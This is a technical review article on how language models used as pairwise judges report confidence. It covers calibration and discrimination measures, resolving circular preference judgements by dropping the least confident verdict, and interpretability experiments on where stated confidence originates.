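# Self-reported confidence in language models and its use in resolving inconsistent judgements

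## Confidence ratings and circular judgements

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. People built these models to write, but soon began using them as graders too. A user can give a model two essays or two pieces of code and ask, in the same message, which is better and how sure it is. The answer to the second question is a confidence rating, usually a percentage.

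A model that answers enough of these questions will contradict itself. For example, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking is consistent with all three judgements. An obvious solution is to discard the judgement with the lowest confidence rating. Whether that works depends on what the ratings measure and how such circles arise.

### Models as judges

The practice is called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes its aim as approximating human preferences and distinguishes two forms. In direct assessment, the judge gives one item an absolute score, such as 7 out of 10. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two items and picks the better one on some criterion, such as accuracy or urgency. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, call model judges the default way to evaluate open-ended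 model output, because human raters can apply subtle criteria but cannot keep up with the volume.

The goal of comparing in pairs is nearly always to rank many things. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses caseworkers who must decide which homeless households get help first, and triage nurses who must decide which patient to see next. Ordering a long list in one go is hard for people, and models do it unreliably, with output that changes with the order of the list, its length and the wording of the request. Comparing two cases is a smaller task with a shorter prompt, and well-studied methods can turn many such comparisons into one ranking. The drawback is the number of questions, since fifty households make 1,225 pairs.

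Absolute scores need far fewer calls than pairwise comparisons, but they drift. A model may give one answer a 4 and then, much later in the batch, give a slightly better one a 3. *From Weights to Words* (2026) prefers pairs because the judge can compare two answers without keeping a steady scale. According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), pairwise verdicts tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement.

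In pairwise comparisons, the order of the two items in the prompt can decide the verdict. An order reversal is a change of verdict when the same two items appear in the opposite order. How often this happens depends on the judge. Li and colleagues swapped the order on 1,850 pairs from two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, changed its verdict on 1.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. The older and much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini picked the first response in both orders on 83 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, and the second response in both orders on another 16. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two search results was more relevant, and found reversals on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs.

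The usual precaution, which *TrustJudge* (2025) treats as part of the standard method, is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time. Researchers disagree about what to do with a pair when its verdict flips. *From Weights to Words* discards it, Yu and colleagues count it as a tie, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random. As a result, a flip that one researcher discards can appear in another's data as part of a circle.

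### Three sources of a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for it. A prompt might read: "Here are two summaries of the same article, A and B. Which is more accurate? Reply with one letter, then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your choice is right." The model might reply "A. Confidence: 90." The 90 is its stated confidence, called verbalized confidence in many papers. The model generates this number token by token, like the rest of its reply, and no separate routine calculates it from a record of past successes.

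Prompts ask for confidence in different ways. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) prints one that asks for a score from 0 to 100 but gives a sample reply ending in "Confidence: 0.85", which is on a different scale. A reply of "1" to that prompt could mean certainty or one per cent. *From Weights to Words* asks for one of two words, "clear" or "marginal". Li and colleagues ask for a probability for every permitted verdict, with no explanation, and take the largest. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried asking for the probability together with the answer and also in a second round. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) asks the confidence question several times and averages the numbers.

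Token probability comes from a different place. Before each token appears, the model's output layer gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. When the verdict is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence figure, and nobody has to ask the model for it. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave each of the two candidates its own identifying token, read off the logarithms of the two tokens' probabilities, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and rescaled them so that the two preferences sum to one:

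$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to the token for A, 0.08 to the token for B and 0.20 to other tokens, the preference for A is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of many tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several such rules, but a pairwise verdict rarely needs one.

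The third source is repetition. Models normally choose each token with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model answers "A" in seven runs out of ten, the repeat agreement for A is 0.7. The rationale, given in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers. The paper also warns that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model with a fixed misconception, for example, will repeat it in every run. Ten runs also take ten times as much compute as one, or twenty times as much if each run must be repeated with the order swapped.

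The three figures can differ for the same verdict. A model could write "90", give the token for A a probability of 0.99, and choose A in only seven of ten runs. Studies comparing these sources disagree about which is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* finds that the best one can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

Someone who can reach a model only through text can still get its stated confidence and repeat agreement. Getting token probabilities requires either a copy of the model or a provider that returns them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, classing stated and sampled confidence as "black-box" and token probabilities as "white-box". It is unclear how many providers return token probabilities. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) names GPT among the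 closed models that do not, while *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, which makes GPT, among the providers that do, along with DeepSeek and xAI. Both could be right if access differs between models, so it is worth checking the particular model before relying on its token probabilities.

Stated confidence gets so much attention partly because access to token probabilities is patchy. Another reason is Hsiao's (2026) argument, in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, that stated confidence has become a better signal than token probabilities for judging with recent proprietary models, contrary to the standard advice.

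Labels in the literature don't reliably show which of the three measures a number is. Tian and colleagues report a "label probability" for several closed models that didn't provide token probabilities, so the figure is actually repeat agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that agree. Li and colleagues use "confidence" both for numbers that GPT-6 and competing models write and for the output of JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict with a probability for each label and produces no text.

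### When the judgements form a circle

Pairwise verdicts add up to a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. "Beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. A preference cycle is a set of pairwise comparisons that no single ranking can satisfy. The smallest cycle without ties has three members, and Pokharel and colleagues call it a circular triad. *TrustJudge* also counts contradictions that involve ties, where the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

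Suppose a model compares three summaries of the same article, one pair at a time, and returns these verdicts with these stated confidences:

- A over B, at 90%
- B over C, at 80%
- C over A, at 60%

If we ignore order effects and ties, each pair of items has one verdict and one confidence rating. When the model's verdicts on three items are circular, each of the six possible rankings contradicts at least one of them.

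| Ranking, best first | Judgements it overrules |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A (60%) |
| B, C, A | A over B (90%) |
| C, A, B | B over C (80%) |
| A, C, B | B over C (80%) and C over A (60%) |
| B, A, C | A over B (90%) and C over A (60%) |
| C, B, A | A over B (90%) and B over C (80%) |

Three of the rankings contradict only one judgement each, and each of the three puts a different summary first. Every summary has one win and one loss, so the judgements alone give no reason to prefer one of these rankings over the others.

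Fitting a statistical model does not remove the conflict between circular judgements. *From Weights to Words* feeds its verdicts into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that turns wins and losses into one score per item, and remarks that the fit handles transitivity automatically. The scores do always give a consistent order, but that order still overrides any verdicts that conflict with it. If the only verdicts are three that form a circle, and each counts as one win, the model gives all three items the same score.

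In practice, something else tends to break the tie, and it may have nothing to do with quality. Xu and colleagues studied a common kind of leaderboard that ranks models by how well they do against one fixed opponent. If the three summaries are ranked this way with A as the opponent, C wins and B loses, so the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the opponent it is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases. This is a nuisance for a leaderboard, but it is a question of fairness for the households in Pokharel and colleagues' study, because a family's place in the queue would depend on how the software happened to resolve the contradictions.

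The confidence figures seem to offer a better tie-breaker. The model was nearly sure that A beats B, but its confidence that C beats A was close to 50%. C over A therefore looks like the judgement to give up, leaving the ranking A, B, C. (Dropping it and reversing it give the same ranking here, since the other two judgements already put A above C.) This method is called the weakest-link rule, which resolves a cycle by dropping or reversing the comparison with the lowest confidence. Tian and colleagues state the general idea behind it. If a system's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 80% are right 80% of the time, its least confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

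That idea depends on the confidence ratings being informative, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Order reversals provide a test. If one item really is better, one of the two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so a good confidence rating should be low on such pairs. For some judges it is. Li and colleagues found that all 23 of GPT-6's reversals, among pairs with a valid answer in both orders, came with stated confidence below 0.9. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of reversals came at 0.9 or above. Yu and colleagues found that token probability in their four small models was above 0.95 in both orders on about three quarters of the reversed pairs, so the models were nearly certain of both contradictory verdicts. The weakest-link rule uses only which rating is lowest, so it needs discrimination (right answers tending to have higher ratings than wrong ones) but not perfect calibration.

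It also assumes that exactly one judgement in the cycle is wrong, which a cycle doesn't guarantee. If the three summaries do have a true order, the model has made either one mistake or two, depending on which row of the table that order is. If the true order is A, C, B, then B over C and C over A are both wrong. The rule gives up only C over A, the 60% judgement, and returns A, B, C, with B and C still the wrong way round.

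There may also be no true order to recover. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces the study of such cycles to Condorcet's 1785 work on voting and notes that they occur everywhere when the options are nearly equal. If the three summaries are equally good, no verdict is more mistaken than the others. And if the model judged one pair on accuracy and the next on brevity, each verdict may be defensible by itself, including the one given with 60% confidence.

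## How stated confidence relates to accuracy

The weakest-link rule depends on discrimination, but many published figures on stated confidence measure calibration, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model's ratings might separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still mislead anyone who takes the percentages literally. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes this point using the psychological term for discrimination, metacognitive sensitivity.

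The evidence below comes from quiz, exam and other questions with known answers. Researchers need an answer key to count mistakes, and preferences often don't have one.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Let $p_i$ be its stated confidence in answer $i$, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

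Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between ratings and observed accuracy. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by rating, finds the gap in each bin between the average rating and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average rating and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are right. If a bin holds 100 answers with an average rating of 90%, and 75 of them are right, that bin's gap is 0.15. The result can depend on how the researcher chooses the bins. Ten bins of equal width are common.

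The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. It needs no bins, and it has another attraction. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by shading its ratings up or down. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

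AUROC is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. If $R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, and the area under it equals the chance just defined. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random ratings would give. AUROC does not exist for a model that makes no mistakes, and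 it is imprecise for a model that makes few, which is a real problem with frontier models on easy benchmarks.

### Two judges

Two judges each answer ten questions and get eight right. Judge 1 states 80% confidence in every answer. Judge 2 states 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the eight right answers | 80% | 99% |
| Rating on the two wrong answers | 80% | 95% |
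| ECE, each distinct rating as its own bin | 0 | 0.198 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.181 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Judge 1's ECE is zero because the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is $(8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2)/10 = 0.16$. Its AUROC is 0.5 because, in all sixteen pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, both answers have the same confidence.

Judge 2 is off by 0.01 on eight answers and by 0.95 on two, which gives an ECE of $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.198$. Its Brier score is $(8 \times 0.01^2 + 2 \times 0.95^2)/10$, or about 0.181. In all sixteen pairs the right answer has the higher rating. (With ten equal-width bins, 95% and 99% would share the top bin, where the average rating is 98.2% and the accuracy 80%, and the ECE would be 0.182.)

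Judge 1 has the better ECE and Brier score, but its ratings don't show which two of its answers are wrong. Judge 2's ratings do, because it gave its two wrong answers the lowest ratings. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding errors.

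It may seem odd that the Brier score prefers Judge 1, since it is meant to favour informative ratings. A standard decomposition shows why. If each distinct rating has its own bin and $\bar{y}$ is overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The first term is a penalty for miscalibration. The second, called resolution, is a credit for ratings at which accuracy differs from the average. The last term depends only on the share of answers that are right. For Judge 1 the sum is $0 - 0 + 0.16$. For Judge 2 it is $0.181 - 0.16 + 0.16$. Judge 2 gets the maximum credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, but its penalty is slightly larger than that credit because it puts 95% on answers that are always wrong.

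The decomposition also gives a rough test for papers that report a Brier score but no AUROC. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, $\bar{y}$, would have a Brier score of $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. A model can score lower than this only if its accuracy varies with its stated confidence.

### Recalibration

Judge 2's fault looks easy to fix by recalibration, which means fitting a map from ratings to observed accuracy on questions with known answers, then applying it to later ratings. For Judge 2, the map would turn 99% into 100% and 95% into 0%, reducing both ECE and Brier score to zero on these ten answers. But two wrong answers are too few for a reliable map. A real one needs many more, and a separate set of questions to test it on. Recalibration would not change Judge 1's ratings, because it rates every answer 80% and 80% of its answers are correct.

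Recalibrating confidence ratings with a strictly increasing map $f$ cannot change discrimination, because $f(p_i) > f(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$, and tied ratings stay tied. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it stays the same. The lowest rating in a preference cycle also remains the lowest.

Accuracy does not always rise with the rating, so the fitted map may not be increasing. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) split each of nine models' ratings on 100 questions into a bottom 30%, a middle 40% and a top 30%. Accuracy generally rose from band to band, but not always. A map that follows a dip in accuracy reverses the order of some ratings, and a map that flattens the dip creates ties. Either can change the AUROC.

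Recalibrating each kind of question separately can also change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence on mathematics, and 75% of the time when it states 80% on law. After recalibration, the law answer has the higher rating. The improvement comes from using information about the subject that the raw number did not include.

No map can separate answers that share a rating. This matters a great deal for small models because their ratings bunch at the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven openly available models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers whose count gives a model's size). On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50. AUROC ran from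 0.527 to 0.683, and most of the ratings' ability to separate correct from incorrect answers came from the few below the ceiling.

Retraining the model can improve discrimination, unlike rescaling its ratings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports this for Google's Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions, counted how many were right, and trained the model to state a confidence that matched the count. The AUROC on held-out questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from the model's token probabilities before training.

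That success came after a first attempt, which Cacioli had registered in advance, lowered AUROC to 0.509. The first attempt trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. Even the successful version left nearly all the model's ratings at either 5% or 95%, and it reduced the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%.

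### Calibration in recent models

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that the stated confidence of chat models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. This finding made it seem reasonable to ask a model for a numerical confidence, but the models in the study are now several generations old.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 more recent models. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, which its creators wrote and keep private so that no model can train on them. The questions are split equally among four categories: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The models were told in the prompt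 that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7%. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

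Accuracy predicts these scores poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69% of the questions right, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213, and Gemini's ECE was about twice Claude's. Within the GPT-5 family, the setting with the least reasoning scored 0.141, the standard setting 0.117 and the highest 0.121, so reasoning beyond the standard setting did not improve the score.

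ffrench-Constant and colleagues report no AUROC, but the test from the Brier decomposition applies. If Opus 4.6 had rated every answer at 76%, it would have scored $0.76 \times 0.24$, about 0.182. Its actual score is much lower, so its accuracy must vary a lot with its rating. Flash-Lite got 55.3% of its answers right and would have scored about 0.247 by writing "55" every time. It did much worse by giving varied ratings, although this alone doesn't settle whether those ratings rank its answers correctly.

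The result for Opus 4.6 is encouraging, but the mix of questions may partly explain it. Most of the models were good at the calculations, and strong models tended to fall back on 25% for the unknowable questions. Even ratings that only distinguished those two categories would lower the Brier score.

Small models greatly overstate their accuracy on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) draws its main results on stated confidence from five open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, under five wordings of the prompt, and then rated their confidence in their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, they got between 16% and 29% right. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the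 token probability for the same answers.

The models' overconfidence varies with the difficulty of the questions and, to some extent, the wording of the prompt. On four easier benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence was usually close to or lower than that of token probability. The ratings stay high on harder questions because of how models produce them. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed overconfidence on MMLU-Pro by no more than 10 points for four of the five models, but reduced Llama 3.2 3B's from 60 points to 32. The 32-point figure rests on a single prompt wording, because Llama gave too few readable ratings under the others.

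Even when confidence is measured from token probabilities, calibration results depend on how the probability is defined. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the raw probability of the chosen label, and again after rescaling the probabilities of the permitted labels to sum to one. The two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B on a sentiment task, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones.

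### Discrimination in recent models

For discrimination, the widest comparison of stated confidence is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026). In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no request to reason first. Some of the resulting AUROC values:

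| Model | Developer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.792 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0.771 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.734 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 0.498 |

A figure of 0.806 means that a randomly chosen right answer from Opus 4.6 has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about four times in five, counting ties as half. That is far better than chance, but many mistakes still have higher ratings than some correct answers. Opus 4.6 got 95.1% of the questions right, so the estimate is based on only about 74 mistakes.

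Flash-Lite had by far the worst calibration on *Confidence Bench*, yet it discriminates about as well here as GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different questions, but it fits the lesson of the two judges.

The average across models was highest for applied subjects such as law and medicine, at 0.750, and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science, at 0.655 and 0.662. Cacioli treats this pattern as reliable across the 33 models but not within any single one. When he randomly split a model's questions in half, the two halves gave quite different rankings of subjects.

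AUROC can rise from one model to its successor even when the successor rates the errors it repeats almost as confidently. Cacioli took questions that an older model got wrong with a confidence of 70 or more and checked how its successor answered them. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's 80 such errors and rated the ones it repeated 7.9 points lower on average. Its self-monitoring improved, and AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. AUROC rose more between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from 0.565 to 0.771. Gemma 4 corrected 82.6% of 321 such errors but lowered its rating on the rest by only 2.7 points. On 32 questions that it newly got wrong, its average rating was 90.8. Gemma 4 makes fewer confident errors than Gemma 3, but the ones it makes are still hard to spot from its ratings.

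These values may not carry over to other tasks. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The rank correlation between their AUROCs on that test and on MMLU was 0.00. If the models' rankings can differ that much between two sets of questions with known answers, a high AUROC on MMLU is weak evidence about pairwise verdicts. Anyone using a particular judge's ratings would do better to measure their discrimination on the kind of comparisons it will judge.

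### Errors in the measurements

To calculate any of these figures, software has to find a rating in the model's reply, and sometimes there isn't one. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that under one wording of a sentiment question, only one of Mistral 7B's 500 replies (0.2%) contained a readable rating, while three other wordings produced one at least 94% of the time. The share of readable ratings under the first wording rose to 32% when they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

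Researchers have no agreed way to handle the missing ratings. Karmakar and Chatterjee drop them, and leave a combination of model, benchmark and wording out of their averages if fewer than 80% of its replies are readable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues record a confidence of 25% and a random answer when a reply has no valid choice, because dropping such replies would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better.

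The first version of Cacioli's atlas filled in a confidence of 50 wherever the software found no number, which included 980 of the 1,500 questions for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. The model's AUROC was 0.530, and Cacioli described it as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 answers with genuine ratings, the AUROC is 0.800, though this figure also needs caution because those answers aren't a random sample. In a pairwise task, a filled-in 50 would often be the lowest rating in its cycle, and the weakest-link rule would then overrule a verdict because of a formatting fault.

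Mistakes in marking the answers cause similar problems. Two of Cacioli's studies apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. Both studies measure confidence by token probability, not by what the model states. The first, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), seemed to provide a real example of the two judges. On trivia questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the better ECE, at 0.089 against 0.112 for Mistral 7B, while Mistral had the better discrimination, with a $d_a$ of 1.97 against 1.39. $d_a$ is the distance between the confidence distributions of right and wrong answers, in units of their spread.

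This example has not held up. The area under the curve in the same study already ranked the two models in the opposite order, with 0.773 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. A check against human markers then showed that the scoring software had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to find a correct answer inside a longer sentence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reports that, with corrected marks, Llama leads Mistral on both measures of discrimination, by 0.833 to 0.792 on AUROC and 1.35 to 1.12 on $d_a$. The arithmetic of the two judges doesn't depend on this example.

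Cacioli also withdrew the claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence. In the earlier versions, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness across four models was −1.00. After the correction, it was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on another.

If a user keeps only the half of the answers with the highest token probability, accuracy rises, and it rises more for models with a higher AUROC. The untuned Llama 3 8B, with an AUROC of 0.847, went from 47.8% to 74.0%, while Gemma 2 9B, with an AUROC of 0.760, went from 62.7% to 80.1%. This pattern held across all four models tested, which is weak evidence but consistent with AUROC measuring something of practical use.

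### Easy questions and hard ones

An AUROC calculated over a mixed set of questions can be high even if the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the hard questions. Suppose a model answers ten easy questions, all correctly, and rates each answer at 95%. It also answers ten hard questions, gets five right, and rates each answer at 60%. Pairing each of the 15 right answers with each of the 5 wrong ones gives 75 pairs. In 50 of them, the right answer is to an easy question and has the higher rating. The other 25 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is $(50 + 12.5)/75$, or 0.83, over all the questions, but 0.5 over the hard ones alone.

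This is a serious worry for the weakest-link rule, because the contradictions it has to resolve may well be concentrated among difficult comparisons.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, find something like this pattern. They asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about their own ability, such as whether they could answer a question without seeing a supporting passage. The questions came from six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 from each. For each question, they estimated how confident the models tended to be as a group and how well the group tended to do. They then removed questions on which nearly all models agreed, keeping only those where 10% to 90% of the models were confident and 10% to 90% were right.

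On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, the correlation between confidence and performance fell from 0.591 to 0.230 when the agreed questions were removed. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 0.431 to 0.075, and on an easier set of mathematics problems it fell from 0.209 to zero. Moran and Whiting describe this as a collapse across all benchmarks, but the correlation fell only from 0.360 to 0.344 when they asked models that had solved one of the easier mathematics problems with help whether they could have solved it without help.

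Some fall is also to be expected because removing the extremes from a dataset tends to weaken a correlation, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. The figures also describe the average of many models' yes-or-no judgements, mostly made before answering, rather than one model's ratings of answers it has already given. So the study doesn't show that stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 on contested questions, but it does make the high values from mixed benchmarks less reassuring.

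Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities in particular. If it does, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't. On most benchmarks this was barely true, and among models of equal accuracy the effect disappeared. The exception was the easier mathematics set, where models with reasoning training often solved the problem while judging whether they could. On that set, the average confidence of all the models was a better predictor of whether GPT-4o would be right than GPT-4o's own repeated judgements, with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.630.

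A model's confidence ratings would help to locate a mistake when repairing a cycle, whether they reflect private self-knowledge or a general sense of which questions are hard. The ratings must still distinguish right judgements from wrong ones among the contested comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that language models' stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, beyond reflecting how hard the question is. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.87 for stated confidence. Ratings were still 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for the strength of the evidence, the quality of the information and the format of the prompt. The difference is small on a 100-point scale, but the study's measures of difficulty don't explain it.

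*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly, by comparing only answers to questions that the same number of other models had solved. It tests an alternative to stated confidence, an estimate that draws on experience. With difficulty held constant, this estimate had an AUROC above 0.5 in 35 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Its AUROC was on average 0.05 higher than that of stated confidence, compared with 0.08 higher when difficulty varied. The estimate therefore captures information about which answers are wrong beyond how hard the question is for other models, and stated confidence misses some of that information.

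## Where the stated number comes from and what noise it carries

When a model writes "90" after an answer, the number might depend on an internal state that tracks how good the answer is, or it might imitate the way people express confidence about similar questions. If the rating depends on an internal state, changing that state should change the rating, even when the question and answer stay the same. If the rating is pure imitation, it should follow the topic and tone of the question and depend little on how good the answer is.

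Researchers can test this on open models because they can read and overwrite a model's intermediate calculations. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to push them in a chosen direction. A probe can show that the activations contain some piece of information, but showing that the information affects the output requires an intervention such as steering.

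### A rating formed before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model forms its confidence rating. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google. They had Gemma answer trivia questions, then showed it each answer again, followed by a request to choose a confidence category. Two tokens mattered, the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the rating. The line break comes before the request, so its activations can't reflect that a rating is coming. If Gemma worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should not affect the rating.

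Steering at the line break pushed ratings up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed them, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with the information moving from the line break to the colon. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, and the rating fell to the lowest category. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, partly restored the rating.

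In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers took the line-break activations from a question where Gemma had reported low confidence and put them into one where it had reported high confidence. Its confidence rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused some general disruption but no comparable shift, so the line break carries information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer. In a further analysis, these activations explained much of the variation in ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not.

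This is strong evidence against pure imitation, but the model may still have learned from human writing which words or numbers go with which internal state. The result also doesn't show that the state predicts accuracy well. Gemma's AUROC in this experiment was 0.71, which is well above chance, but many wrong answers still got high ratings. The swaps moved activations between different questions, so they can't show whether the state separates a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

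### Confidence and the choice to abstain

If the internal state does more than produce ratings, it should also affect other behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether models answer a question or abstain. They put 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They recorded the token probability of each answer and then, in a separate request, asked the model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later the models got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

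In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability and question difficulty. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.32 to 0.43, so stated confidence is not just the token probability put into words.

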